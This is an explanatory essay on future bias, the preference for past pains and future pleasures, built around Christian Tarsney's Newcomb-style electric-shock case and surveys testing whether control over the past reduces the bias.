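# Christian Tarsney on future bias: whether it is rational to care more about future than past experiences

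## Future bias and the usual defences of it

Future bias is the preference, other things equal, for having one's pleasures in the future and one's pains in the past. Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, gave the best-known illustration in his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A patient needs a safe but extremely painful operation, which surgeons must perform without anaesthetic. Afterwards the hospital gives patients a drug that makes them forget it. She wakes up and asks the nurse whether her operation is over, but the nurse isn't sure which of two patients she is. Either she had a ten-hour operation yesterday or she will have a one-hour operation today. Parfit expected most people in her position to hope they had the ten-hour operation yesterday, even though their lives would then contain nine more hours of agony.

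The drug prevents memories of the operation from affecting the comparison. Remembering a terrible operation is unpleasant, so a patient who remembered it would still face some of its bad effects.

Suppose the patient counts one hour of past pain as equal to *w* hours of future pain. Time neutrality means *w* = 1, so an experience has the same weight whether it is past or future. Past discounting means *w* is between 0 and 1, and past indifference means *w* = 0. She will hope she had the long operation yesterday whenever 10*w* is less than 1, so a weight just under a tenth is enough. Some philosophers allow a weight of zero. Podgorski's short book on the debate, *Rationality and Time Bias* (2025), cites Chris Heathwood's view that one may reasonably prefer any amount of past pain to the slightest future pain.

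Ordinary people are not uniformly biased towards the future. *Bias Towards the Future* (2022), a survey that Tarsney co-wrote, reports an experiment in which most participants preferred ten bad experiences in the past to one in the future. But most also preferred ten good experiences in the past to one in the future. They preferred one future pleasure to two past ones, which would fit their giving past pleasure between a tenth and a half of the weight of future pleasure. In another experiment, roughly half the adults no longer showed the bias when the past pain or pleasure was larger than the future one. Tarsney and his co-authors suspect that the wording affected this result, because asking people which of two persons they would rather be invites them to view the two lives from outside.

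Future bias differs from near bias, which is the preference for having good experiences sooner and bad ones later. A person with near bias compares two future times, such as dinner tonight and dinner next week. Callender (2022) points out in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?* that economists have studied near bias at great length and mostly ignore the past, while philosophers tend to dismiss near bias as irrational and argue about future bias.

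Christian Tarsney, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, works mainly on ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of AI, with a side interest in future bias. In *Thank goodness that's Newcomb*, Tarsney (2017) uses an older name for future bias, the temporal value asymmetry. Some later writers reserve the older term for the tendency to value an event more when it is in the future than when it is equally far in the past.

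### Relief and the passage of time

One defence of the bias goes back to the logician Arthur Prior, who in 1959 asked what people mean when they say "Thank goodness that's over". Someone whose headache has just stopped is glad that it is *past*. She is surely not glad that it ends before noon on Tuesday, because she could have known that on Monday without feeling relieved, or that it comes earlier than some other event. Prior concluded that pastness must be a real feature of the world that a list of dates leaves out.

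That puts him on one side of an old dispute about time. According to the A-theory, one moment is objectively present, and which moment that is changes. Latham, Miller, Tarsney and colleagues (2022) call this change robust passage in *Belief in Robust Temporal Passage (Probably) Does Not Explain Future-Bias*. According to the B-theory, there is no such change. Events are earlier than, later than or simultaneous with one another, and "past" only describes an event's position relative to the speaker, much as "left" does. B-theorists reply to Prior that relief requires a belief that the pain is past, and that this belief is true as long as the pain ended before the person formed it.

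Prior argued from our relief when something bad is over to the view that time really passes. Someone defending future bias wants to argue in the other direction, that it is reasonable to care more about what is coming because time passes. The passage of time would at least give this concern a difference between past and future to respond to, whereas on the B-theory, which denies that time passes, special concern for the future looks as odd as special concern for things on one's left.

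The trouble is in saying why the difference should matter. Podgorski goes through the main versions of the A-theory and finds no help in them. If only the present exists, past and future pains are equally unreal. If everything exists and presentness moves along it like a spotlight, they are equally real. On the popular "growing block" view the past exists and the future does not yet, which if anything is a reason to care more about the past. Only a "shrinking block", where the future exists and the past has dropped out of existence, has the asymmetry the right way round, and almost nobody believes in it. Hare (2013), in *Time*, adds that a shrinking block would justify too much. It would support future bias about every kind of bad event, yet he reports no such bias about his daughter's dental surgery when she is far away and out of contact. In that case he would simply rather she had the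 less painful operation, whenever it falls. (When he imagines sitting by her bed, the bias comes back.)

Another test case involves time travel. A patient can either have a one-hour operation tomorrow or travel to the Middle Ages and have a two-hour one there. The longer operation lies centuries in the past but is still ahead of her, and hardly anyone would choose it. Podgorski takes this as a sign that people care about what comes next in their own experience, which need not match what comes next in the history of the world. If so, robust passage is the wrong basis for justifying future bias. The reaction is informative even if time travel is impossible.

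### The past is out of reach

The other standard defence is practical. Nobody can do anything about yesterday's operation, so worrying about it is a waste, and not worrying is a good habit. Suhler and Callender (2012), in *Thank Goodness that Argument is Over*, developed the evolutionary form of this idea. A desire about the future can help to bring about its own satisfaction by moving a creature to act, but a desire about the past cannot. Natural selection would therefore favour creatures that care more about the future than the past.

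The psychological evidence fits this account reasonably well. People feel more when they anticipate an experience than when they look back on it, and their valuations differ accordingly. iCog's *Is the future more valuable than the past?* describes experiments in which people awarded an accident victim 42% more compensation when they imagined the suffering as still to come. Suhler and Callender see their account as undercutting arguments like Prior's, since robust passage isn't needed to explain the relief if selection already explains it.

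Explaining the bias does not justify it, though. Opponents use the same evolutionary story to argue that the bias is a rule of thumb people have mistaken for an insight into what matters. Control is also a poor guide to what is worth wanting. Podgorski observes that it does not seem reasonable to prefer a pleasure one controls to an identical pleasure one doesn't, and that people want pleasures to lie ahead even when they have no influence over them. Defenders are left with the modest claim that the bias is useful and harmless. Experiments, some of them Tarsney's, have since tested whether either explanation is true of actual people. Whether the bias is harmless depends on whether it can ever affect what anyone does.

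### Can anyone act on it?

For a long time philosophers assumed that nobody could act on future bias. Dan Moller stated the reasoning in 2002: every option open to an agent concerns the present or the future, so nobody can ever choose the worse of two options because it lies in the past. Parfit's patient can hope that her operation is already over, but she can't choose whether it is. Near bias looked more serious because it makes people choose smaller pleasures over larger ones.

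Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, describes a case in which the bias does damage when combined with risk aversion. His agent is risk-averse enough to accept slightly more pain on average for a smaller gap between the good and bad outcomes. On Monday she enters hospital with an even chance of each of two courses of surgery. The early course is four hours on Tuesday and one on Thursday, and the late course is three hours on Thursday. After any operation she will have amnesia for several days.

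On Monday the hospital offers a pill that shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthens it by 31 minutes if she is on the late one. On Wednesday, when she cannot tell whether Tuesday's operation happened, it offers another pill that lengthens Thursday's pain by 30 minutes if she is on the early course and shortens it by 30 if she is on the late one. Suppose she is indifferent to past pain. The pain ahead of her, in minutes, is as follows.

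| | Monday, no pill | Monday, with first pill | Wednesday, first pill only | Wednesday, with both pills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early course | 300 | 271 | 31 | 61 |
| Late course | 180 | 211 | 211 | 181 |
| Gap | 120 | 60 | 180 | 120 |
| Average | 240 | 241 | 121 | 121 |

She takes the first pill because it halves the gap between the two courses while adding only one minute of pain on average. By Wednesday she no longer counts the four hours on Tuesday, so the early course has become the good outcome and the late course the bad one. She takes the second pill too, because it narrows that gap by an hour without adding any pain on average. Together, the pills add 30 minutes of pain and remove 29 on the early course, and add 31 and remove 30 on the late course. Either way, she has one more minute of pain on Thursday and no benefit in return. Dougherty calls her a "pain pump".

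This works even if she gives past pain some weight. With these figures, the second pill still reduces her risk as long as she gives past pain less than five-eighths of the weight of future pain. Foreseeing the whole sequence doesn't help her, because on each day she prefers to take that day's pill whatever she does about the other one. Her Monday self and her Wednesday self are in effect playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

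It isn't obvious that the pump shows future bias to be irrational. One could blame risk aversion instead, since its usual defence, that an extra dollar matters less to the rich than to the poor, doesn't carry over easily to minutes of equally bad pain. Or one could deny that being open to exploitation over time is irrational, since anyone whose preferences change is open to it. Dougherty answers that a person who changes her politics no longer endorses her old views, whereas a future-biased person endorses her bias all along, including the conflicting preferences it gives her on different days. He concludes "somewhat hesitantly" that the bias is irrational. His hesitation seems right to me, because the pump counts against the combination of future bias and risk aversion, and the case against future bias in particular rests on the point about endorsement.

 

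The pump counts against a combination of attitudes, and the case against future bias in particular rests on the point about endorsement.

In *Against Time Bias*, Greene and Sullivan (2015) combine future bias with a wish to avoid regret. Jack wins a free restaurant dinner and may take it on any night of the week, all equally good. If he goes on Monday, then on Tuesday he will wish he had chosen a later night, so that the dinner still lay ahead. The same goes for every night except the last. To avoid regret, he must therefore put the dinner off as long as he can, even though waiting brings him no extra pleasure. Greene and Sullivan think the problem is worse if he is indifferent to past pleasure. He might then turn down a cookie now for a slightly smaller one in an hour, because once both times have passed he won't regret having had less.

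This argument is weaker than the pain pump argument. Podgorski objects that someone who picks the smaller cookie will regret it at once, while both cookies are still in the future. Without the smaller cookie, the example only shows a man saving a treat for the end of the week, which is hardly absurd. The argument also requires avoiding regret to matter more than everything else a person cares about, and few people want to live like that.

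### Who thinks the bias is rational

Most readers think Parfit accepts the bias, although Callender finds him not entirely clear about this. Prior and Heathwood accept it too. Greene and Sullivan reject both it and near bias and argue for complete time neutrality, as does David Brink, and Dougherty reluctantly sides with them. Their simplest argument is that a rational person does not let arbitrary differences affect her preferences, and whether a pain is past or future is an arbitrary difference. Anyone who agrees with David Hume that basic preferences need no reasons will reject the first premise.

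Podgorski finds no strong argument that rationality requires future bias, and thinks its defenders can at best show that it is permissible. But he also thinks the arguments against it from exploitation and regret rest on very controversial assumptions, so the debate depends heavily on whether Hume was right. Both sides therefore have to rely on the intuition about the hospital bed more than they would like.

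Dougherty's argument needs risk aversion to get from future bias to action, and Greene and Sullivan's needs regret. Tarsney's 2017 case, a direct choice between a greater pain in the past and a lesser one in the future, needs neither, but one version of it depends on a dispute over Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. A very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the closed box, and nothing if it foresaw that she would take both. According to evidential decision theory, she should choose the act that would be the best news, given everything it is evidence for. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the closed box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has one of $11,000, so she should take only the closed box. According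 to causal decision theory, she should choose the act whose effects are best in expectation. Her choice cannot change what is already in the closed box, so she should take both, which leaves her $1,000 richer either way. The two theories disagree because her choice is evidence about something in the past that it does not cause, and a past pain could play the same role as the contents of the closed box.

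## A choice between more pain in the past and less in the future

In Tarsney's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor kidnaps a woman, holds her for a week, and gives her a long series of electric shocks. Before letting her go, it offers her the chance to give herself one more. It had already predicted her choice, and gave her fewer shocks during the week if it expected her to accept and more if it expected her to refuse. Tarsney described the case this way in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Christian Tarsney on future bias and a possible solution to moral fanaticism* (2021), and pointed out that it involves no time travel. Her choice can't change the past week, but it is evidence about how bad the week was, just as taking only the closed box in Newcomb's original problem is evidence that the box is full.

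If she follows evidential decision theory and cares equally about all her pain, she will accept, because accepting is good news about a much larger number of shocks. If she doesn't care about past pain at all, she will refuse, because only the last shock still matters to her. Tarsney concludes that future bias can affect which actions, as well as which hopes and feelings, are rational.

### When to accept the shock

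*Future bias in action* (2021), a survey that Tarsney ran with Andrew Latham, Kristie Miller and James Norton, provides numbers for the case. In its story, the kidnappers are aliens called the Predictors. A captive who accepts the last shock has already had 10,000, which makes 10,001 in total, while one who refuses has had 10,100. The story also has a time traveller, who carries news of the captive's choice a week into the past. The calculation here uses the survey's numbers only as an illustration and leaves out the time traveller at first.

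Let *w* again be the weight of past pain, with a future shock counting as 1, and let the predictor be right with probability *r* whichever way the captive chooses. If she accepts, she has probably had 10,000 shocks, but with probability 1 − *r* she has had 10,100. If she refuses, the probabilities are the other way round. Her expected pain, with past shocks weighted by *w*, is therefore:

- Accept: 1 + *w*(10,100 − 100*r*)
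- Refuse: *w*(10,000 + 100*r*)

According to evidential decision theory, she should accept when 100*w*(2*r* − 1) is greater than 1, where 100 is the difference in past shocks and 1 is the shock still to come. With a perfect predictor, *r* is 1, so she should accept if *w* is above 0.01. If *w* is 0.02, the expression equals 1.6 with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, so she should accept, and 0.8 with one who is right 70% of the time, so she should refuse.

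| Weight of a past shock | Predictor's accuracy needed for accepting to be better |
|---|---|
| 1 (time neutrality) | above 50.5% |
| 0.1 | above 55% |
| 0.02 | above 75% |
| 0.01 or less | no accuracy is enough |

Two people can agree about the facts and about decision theory and still act differently because they give past pain different weights. But not everyone with future bias will refuse the shock. Parfit's patient hopes for the ten-hour operation yesterday if her weight for past pain is just under a tenth, and with that weight she would accept the shock from even a fairly poor predictor. *Bias Towards the Future* describes future-biased evidential decision theorists as treating the evidence about their past pain as irrelevant, but that is strictly true only of those who are indifferent to the past. For people who merely discount it, the result depends on the numbers. For any given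 degree of bias, there are numbers of past and future shocks at which the bias affects the choice. For example, if refusing indicated only two extra past shocks, a captive facing a perfect predictor would refuse at any weight below a half.

The choice is simpler for causal decision theorists. However many shocks the captive has already had, accepting adds one more and takes none away. She should therefore refuse even if she is time-neutral, so the bias makes no difference to what she should do.

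That changes if her choice might affect the past. Suppose the time traveller reports her answer to the Predictors before they start. Accepting then causes the smaller number of past shocks, and a causal decision theorist should use the same formula as an evidential one, with *r* as the probability that the number of shocks matches her choice. As *Bias Towards the Future* summarises a footnote in Tarsney's 2017 paper, causal decision theorists need only regard backward causation as a possibility they can't rule out. Suppose the captive gives probability *q* to her choice settling how many shocks she had, and otherwise thinks it has no effect on the past. She should accept when 100*wq* is greater than 1. A probability just over 1% is enough if she is time-neutral, but no probability is high enough if she is indifferent to the past.

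### From the shock to the passage of time

Tarsney uses the case to argue that, because future bias can guide action, we cannot defend it as a useful heuristic for a world in which causes come before their effects. The only other standard defence appeals to the passage of time, so B-theorists cannot use it. He concludes that accepting the B-theory may require us to substantially revise our attitudes to past and future experiences.

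The best supported claim here is that the bias can guide action. One could resist it by rejecting evidential decision theory, and Tarsney acknowledges in the interview that some people will see the case as one more example of the theory giving a silly answer. But a causal decision theorist can resist it only if she is practically certain that her choice can't affect the past. Philosophers also disagree about the cases with time travel. Nikk Effingham and Huw Price have argued that in some Newcomb problems involving time travel or foreknowledge, information about the future makes the evidential choice rational. *The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (2024) finds their arguments uncompelling.

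The bias can also guide action in ordinary life, without a predictor. *Agency, Experience, and Future Bias* (Kauppinen 2018) adapts Dougherty's example of a man named Tom, who thinks he ought to endure five hours' worth of unpleasantness this week for the sake of others. He spends five hours at a soup kitchen, each as unpleasant as he expected. But he gives past unpleasantness a fifth of the weight of future unpleasantness, so at the end of his shift he thinks he has sacrificed only one hour's worth and owes four more. He stays another four hours, then discounts those in the same way. If he carries on like this, his total approaches 25 hours. Tom can't change his past, but what he thinks he owes depends on how much he has already suffered. Few people reason like Tom, but his case shows that the bias could affect decisions even if everyone rejected evidential decision theory.

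### Can a good rule of thumb fail here?

The argument is less secure when it moves from the claim that future bias can guide action to the claim that it fails as a heuristic. A rule of thumb can be worth having even if it sometimes goes wrong. Nobody expects to meet the Predictors, and the benefit of a disposition that kept our ancestors from brooding over things they couldn't change might have outweighed the risk of 99 unnecessary shocks.

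This is a good reason to have the disposition, but a weak reason to act on it when one knows it doesn't fit the situation. A captive who understands how her past shocks are connected with her choice can't justify ignoring them by pointing out that the past is *usually* irrelevant to our choices. If she still thinks they matter less, she needs some other reason. In the interview, Tarsney says that in the 2017 paper he took most of us to be about as indifferent to past pain when our choices bear on it as when they don't. That would suggest that our indifference doesn't come from the past being practically irrelevant. He now says that the survey undercut this view, because participants' judgements did shift.

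A causal decision theorist can also object that, in the version without time travel, the captive can't affect her past shocks. If causal decision theory is correct, ignoring them leads her to the right choice, so the heuristic hasn't failed. It fails only if evidential decision theory is correct or if her choice might affect the past. If it might, a defender of the heuristic can reply that it was meant only for a world where causation runs forwards. The case therefore challenges the causal defence but doesn't refute it.

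Another of Tarsney's arguments against that defence seems stronger to me because it doesn't depend on Newcomb's problem. If being unable to affect an experience were a reason not to care about it, someone who knew she would suffer tomorrow whatever she did should be indifferent to that too, but almost nobody is. Miller (2021) makes the same point about pleasure in *What Time-travel Teaches Us About Future-Bias*. She predicts that people would prefer a future pleasure of 200 units that God has made unavoidable to one of 199 units that they could bring about themselves.

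### Keeping the bias out of decisions

Kauppinen accepts most of the cases against future bias but thinks they show less than their proponents claim. He proposes a principle he calls "Only Action Fixes Utility". If you act on a valuation of an experience, you must keep that valuation whether the experience is future or past, unless you learn something new about the experience. If you never act on the valuation, you may let it change over time. Future bias is therefore permissible as long as it doesn't affect what you do.

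Kauppinen supports this with variations on Parfit's hospital case. On Monday, a patient chooses between a four-hour operation on Tuesday and a two-hour operation on Thursday, and sensibly picks Thursday. She wakes on Wednesday with amnesia and sees the date. He thinks she may be slightly disappointed that the operation is still ahead, but she shouldn't wish she had chosen Tuesday. If the hospital had picked the day without asking her, she could reasonably hope that the longer operation was already over. And if she learns that a clerical error led the surgeons to operate early, she can reasonably be relieved, because her choice turned out to make no difference.

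The principle gives a sensible result for Tom, who must go on counting his five hours as five. Kauppinen doesn't discuss the shock case, but the principle seems to imply that the captive must give past shocks their full weight if she lets them affect her decision. But suppose the Predictors withdraw the offer and tell her that they assigned her at random either to 10,100 past shocks or to 10,000 past shocks and one future shock. Now she is allowed to hope for the 10,100. It is strange that her attitude to the same week of shocks should depend on whether she has an offer to consider. Kauppinen answers a similar worry by saying that people should own their choices, as a soldier who knew what he was signing up for should not complain about the work. That makes sense for the patient who chose Thursday, but it is less convincing for the captive, who never chose to be shocked for a week.

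Even so, Kauppinen's view offers B-theorists a way out of Tarsney's argument. He compares future bias to preferring chocolate ice cream to peppermint, a preference that needs no justification from the passage of time or anything else. Podgorski points out a weakness in comparisons like this. People who prefer chocolate usually have a reason, which is that they enjoy the taste more, but a pain doesn't hurt less for having happened yesterday. Tarsney, who finds the appeal to taste plausible, mentions Parfit's example of an otherwise normal man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose a three-hour operation on a Tuesday over a one-hour operation on the Monday before. Most people think there is something wrong with him, even though he only has an unusual preference about timing. A follower of Hume can insist that he isn't irrational, but then the defence of future bias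 also applies to his preference.

Phillips, in *Why Future-Bias Isn’t Rationally Evaluable*, goes further than Kauppinen and argues that future-biased preferences are neither rational nor irrational. On that view, nobody would be rationally required to abandon them even if the B-theory is true.

### Would the passage of time help?

Tarsney's argument also requires the passage of time to be a better defence of future bias than causation is. Miller uses time travel to argue that it isn't. She distinguishes what is past in the history of the world from what is past in a person's own life, measured by what the philosopher David Lewis called personal time. A time traveller's personal time is roughly the time shown on her watch.

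The choice between an operation now and a longer one in the Middle Ages suggests that people don't ignore a pain just because it is in the world's past. Miller asks whether they discount it even slightly. In Miller's example, a traveller needs three hours of painful dental surgery, and can have it either tomorrow or, by taking a time machine, three hundred years ago. Both operations are equally painful and risky. If it were reasonable to give a pain less weight for being in the world's past, she could reasonably prefer the surgery three hundred years ago. Miller expects her to be indifferent, and thinks she should be.

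An A-theorist might reply that backward time travel is impossible in a world where time really passes, so the example can't show what would be reasonable in such a world. Miller answers that the example still shows what we are responding to. The surgery matters because it is ahead of the traveller in her own life, and lives have earlier and later parts on the B-theory too.

If she is right, A-theorists can justify future bias no better than B-theorists can. Anyone who thinks the bias needs a justification would have to find one other than the passage of time or give the bias up, whatever they believe about time. Tarsney himself finds the defence based on passage appealing, but admits in the interview that it is very hard to spell out. His conclusion about the B-theory therefore holds only if passage, were it real, could justify the bias.

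Miller also doubts that a pain's being in one's own past is a good enough reason to discount it. Her main example is close to Tarsney's. A volunteer in a psychology experiment has temporary amnesia about yesterday. If she agrees to one unit of pain tomorrow, the experimenters will travel back to yesterday and give her five units. If she declines, they will give her seven. Miller would agree to the pain and thinks it irrational to decline, though she expects some readers to disagree. Her small numbers avoid a problem with the survey's story, where a few extra shocks might be barely noticeable after ten thousand. But the example doesn't rule out all discounting, because by the same arithmetic as before, anyone who gives past pain more than half the weight of future pain should also agree.

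### Links with the rest of Tarsney's decision theory

Much of Tarsney's other work is about small probabilities of enormous outcomes. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) examines whether the far future should dominate our decisions when our effects on it are so hard to predict. He has also worked on fanaticism, the willingness to give up a near-certain good for a tiny chance of an astronomically better one. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he treats fanaticism and future bias as separate subjects, but he does draw a practical link between future bias and the ethics of extinction. If it matters whether people achieve their goals, and the past matters too, then we may have a reason to carry on the projects of dead people, including the project of building a lasting civilisation. He credits this idea to Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*.

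Other links can be inferred from Tarsney's work, but they are fairly slight. One involves a causal decision theorist who can't rule out backward causation. Suppose she is time-neutral, maximises expected value and thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that her choice affects the past. She should accept a certain shock now if refusing it would, in that case, have caused more than a million extra shocks last week. This is fanaticism about the past, and she would avoid it if she were completely indifferent to the past.

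Tarsney is attracted to the view that rationality only requires us to avoid stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. His example is a coin toss with two tickets, one paying $1 on heads and the other $2 on tails. The second ticket dominates the first, even though the first pays more on heads.

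If the captive is time-neutral and the predictor is right 90% of the time, accepting gives her a 90% chance of 10,001 total shocks and a 10% chance of 10,101. Refusing gives her a 90% chance of 10,100 and a 10% chance of 10,000. Accepting means 79 fewer shocks on average, but only refusing gives her a chance of the lowest total, 10,000, so accepting doesn't dominate and Tarsney's rule would permit either choice. He has argued elsewhere that background uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about good and bad things that don't depend on the choice, can turn a better average into dominance if it is large enough and has the right shape. His rule might then require a captive to accept if she is very unsure how much other pain her life contains. Some of that other pain is in her past, and a captive who is indifferent to the past would not count it.

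## Does the bias shrink when people can affect the past?

If people care less about the past because they can't affect it, they should care more about it when they can. Tarsney and his co-authors tested this in *Future bias in action*, their survey about the alien Predictors, published online in 2020. Philosophers had already made opposing guesses about the result. Dale Dorsey wrote in 2018 that a time machine or a hotline to God would make little difference, since few people would accept a shorter operation today to undo a ten-hour one yesterday. Kauppinen, who defends future bias only when it doesn't affect decisions, thought people are neutral about time when they make active choices about pleasure and pain.

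### What each explanation predicts

According to the temporal metaphysics hypothesis, people are biased towards the future because they believe, or seem to experience, that time passes. A past shock that the captive can prevent is just as past as any other, so the hypothesis predicts that her power over it will make no difference to how much she cares about it. Tarsney and his co-authors add that being past doesn't come in degrees, so anyone who disregards past pain on these grounds should disregard it no matter how much there is. This second prediction is less secure, because a person could believe that time passes and conclude only that past pain matters less, although the researchers knew of nobody who had defended that position.

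The practical irrelevance hypothesis comes in two versions. On the narrow adaptation version, evolution gave us the bias because our ancestors couldn't affect the past, and the bias no longer depends on what anyone believes. The researchers compare it to our distaste for grass, which presumably evolved because grass has little nutritional value for humans, but which doesn't depend on our believing that. If this version is right, giving people control over the past should leave the bias unchanged. People might also have the bias without thinking it correct, just as they crave fatty food without thinking it good for them.

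On the cognitive mediation version, the bias depends on the belief that the past is out of reach, so it should shrink when that belief changes. The strong form predicts that people who can affect the past will become completely time-neutral. The weak form predicts only that they will become less biased, either because the bias has other sources too or because they can't break a lifelong habit. Since people would be discounting the past for a reason, what they would do should also match what they think best.

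### The eight versions of the story

Every participant imagined that the Predictors had given her electric shocks for several days and that she had lost count of them. She also imagined that the aliens would repair any physical harm and give her a pill that would treat the psychological damage but leave her memories intact, so that she wouldn't worry about after-effects.

Some participants then read that the captive is offered one more shock and that the time traveller will carry her answer into the past. Refusing spares her this future shock, but it means she received more than 10,000 shocks in the past: 10,100 in the unequal version of the story and 10,001 in the equal version.

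Other participants read a story with the same numbers but no offer and no time travel. The Predictors had assigned the captive at random to one of two schedules, and she could only hope for one over the other. In both stories, some participants said what they themselves would choose or hope for, and others said which option was better. They all used a seven-point scale, on which 4 meant no preference and higher numbers meant a stronger preference for having the pain in the past.

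The researchers recruited 1,462 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded 142 people who hadn't answered the questions and 577 who failed a comprehension check, which left 743 participants, with between 80 and 103 for each version.

| Question | Past shocks against one future shock | Favoured pain in the past | Favoured the future shock | No preference | Mean |
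|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which choice is better? | 1 | 64.9% | 24.5% | 10.6% | 4.78 |
| Which choice is better? | 100 | 40.2% | 53.3% | 6.5% | 3.49 |
| Which would you choose? | 1 | 60.2% | 35.9% | 3.9% | 4.42 |
| Which would you choose? | 100 | 60.0% | 36.7% | 3.3% | 4.31 |
| Which schedule is better? | 1 | 83.7% | 4.7% | 11.6% | 5.66 |
| Which schedule is better? | 100 | 66.3% | 28.6% | 5.1% | 4.48 |
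| Which schedule would you hope for? | 1 | 76.2% | 8.8% | 15.0% | 5.43 |
| Which schedule would you hope for? | 100 | 69.0% | 26.0% | 5.0% | 4.73 |

The average was 4.25 for people who had a choice and 5.07 for people who could only hope. The difference is moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations, but too large to attribute to chance. By coincidence, the average was also 4.25 when the stakes were unequal and 5.07 when they were equal, so people were also less biased when more past pain was involved.

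When refusing meant a hundred extra past shocks, 40.2% judged refusing the better choice, but 60.0% said they would refuse. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't show that anyone would act against their own judgement. The researchers suspect that many people can see the case for having less pain overall but still feel drawn to avoiding the future shock. When the stakes were equal, so that refusing would not add to the total pain, they found no significant gap.

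Tarsney and his colleagues cautiously favour weak cognitive mediation, meaning that control over the past reduces the bias but something else must explain the rest. Tarsney later tested, with other colleagues, whether belief in the passage of time explains it. They also call the bias partly responsive to reasons, because people give past pain more weight when they have a practical reason to. That would make the bias unlike a taste in food, though they don't claim to have shown that it is rational.

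The answers about what people *would* choose fit this reading less well than the averages suggest. People were just as ready to refuse a future shock when refusing meant a hundred extra past shocks as when it meant one. If control had made them weigh their past pain, a hundred shocks should have counted for more than one. With equal stakes, over a third said they would accept a future shock to avoid a single past one, while fewer than a tenth hoped for the equivalent schedule. A time-neutral person has no reason to prefer the future shock and should have picked the middle of the scale. Perhaps being made an offer inclines some people to accept it, whatever they think about the past.

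The stronger evidence for cognitive mediation comes from people's judgements about which option was better. At a hundred to one, the share favouring pain in the past was 66.3% for the schedules and 40.2% for the choice. The share who would hope for or choose past pain fell only from 69.0% to 60.0%, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. But the researchers didn't find a significant difference between the two falls, so it would be rash to conclude that control changes people's judgements and not their choices.

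### Who answered, and what they made of the story

Almost half the recruits were excluded, which is common in surveys on Mechanical Turk, where researchers have to screen out bots and people who click through without reading. But the choice story and the schedule story came with different comprehension questions, which might have removed different kinds of people. The final groups were nearly the same size, 379 and 364, so neither question seems to have been much harder than the other, though the people who passed may still have differed between the groups.

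The sample was also young (mean age 34) and mostly male. This matters more for the percentages than for the comparison between stories, because the researchers randomly assigned people to stories. They warn that the results may not hold everywhere, since other researchers have found cultural differences in how people value the past and future.

The strangeness of the story could make the remaining bias look larger than it is. Someone who believes the story and refuses at a hundred to one must give a past shock less than a hundredth of the weight of a future one. But some of those who refused may have doubted that their answer would reach the past. A person who gives past pain a twentieth of the weight of future pain should accept if she believes the story, but refuse if she thinks there is less than a one-in-five chance that her answer makes any difference. Others may have compared the totals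 and seen that 10,100 is only about 1% more than 10,001.

The most serious problem is that people in the choice story, unlike those in the other story, have both control over the past and a decision to make. Hodroj, Latham and colleagues (2024) point out in *The role of causal manipulability in the manifestation of time biases* that later experiments found less future bias when people were choosing, even if they had no control over the past. The fall from 5.07 to 4.25 may therefore reflect the act of choosing.

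Hodroj and colleagues, including Latham and Miller, ran a new study in which participants imagined being an astronaut whose food dispenser serves a meal she hates, either three times on one day a year ago or once in a year's time. Some only stated a preference. Others imagined having a machine with two buttons, one of which would cause the three meals to have happened in the past. If the cognitive mediation hypothesis is right, a smaller proportion of this second group should choose the three past meals. But 22 out of 33 chose them, compared with 18 out of 47 in the first group. When the meal was a favourite one, about half of each group preferred a single future meal to three past ones.

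The new study failed to replicate the 2020 result, but it doesn't strongly refute it. The groups were small, and the reported sample sizes are inconsistent, since excluding 900 people from 1,635 would leave 735, not 753. The new study also compares a choice with a preference, which is the fault it was meant to correct. On the other hand, if both choosing and control reduce the bias, the people with the buttons should have been less biased for two reasons, but they weren't.

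Hodroj and colleagues interpret their result as a fall in "past bias". They suggest that people sometimes prefer bad events to be in the future because they hope to make them less bad, and that the future loses this advantage once the past can be changed too. But a time-neutral person would also prefer one bad meal in the future to three in the past, and three good meals in the past to one in the future. Across both kinds of meal, 40% of those who stated a preference preferred the better total, compared with 22% of those with the buttons. Control seems to have made people care less about how their lives went overall. The stories may explain the difference from the 2020 study, since a week of shocks is much worse than three bad meals and leaves worse memories.

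### The bearing on Tarsney's 2017 argument

The survey is evidence against Tarsney's 2017 assumption that people are about as indifferent to past pain when it bears on a choice as when it doesn't. It therefore gives some support to the causal explanation of the bias, but the support is weaker because the later study did not find the same thing.

His argument about justification is stronger, because a captive who believes the story and still refuses the extra shock needs some defence other than her lack of control. But someone might hope for the schedule with 10,100 past shocks and yet accept the extra shock when it would spare her a hundred earlier ones. Her attitude looks like a sensible policy of not dwelling on what she can't change. B-theorists can defend that much of the bias without appealing to the passage of time, so they may not have to revise their attitudes as much as Tarsney suggested.

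A policy of caring less about experiences people can't affect should apply to the future too. Tarsney and his co-authors propose a reversed experiment in which people can't affect what is coming. If cognitive mediation is right, people should care less about a future pain when it is unavoidable. Tarsney's earlier point about unavoidable suffering rules out only complete indifference to it, so people might still care about it somewhat less than about suffering they could prevent.

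### Memories of pain

People might also want less pain in the past because they don't want to remember it, in which case their concern is partly about the future. Ruth Lee and colleagues tested this in 2022 with a scenario about an illness that causes memory loss. When the memories would never return, most adults hoped to have had ten painful treatments in the past rather than one in the future. When the memories were about to return, adults were evenly split.

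*Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* (Shardlow, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared memory and pain more directly. It asked 325 adults to choose between one hour of painful treatment that they would remember and ten hours that they would permanently forget. Both treatments were in the future for some participants and in the past for others. Only 19 of the 163 people considering future treatment preferred the ten forgotten hours. Among those considering past treatment, 33 of 81 preferred them when waiting to learn which treatment they had had, and 22 of 81 when asked which patient they would rather be. The difference between the news and choice wordings wasn't quite significant, but it was in the direction expected if the mere idea of choosing makes people think about their lives as a whole.

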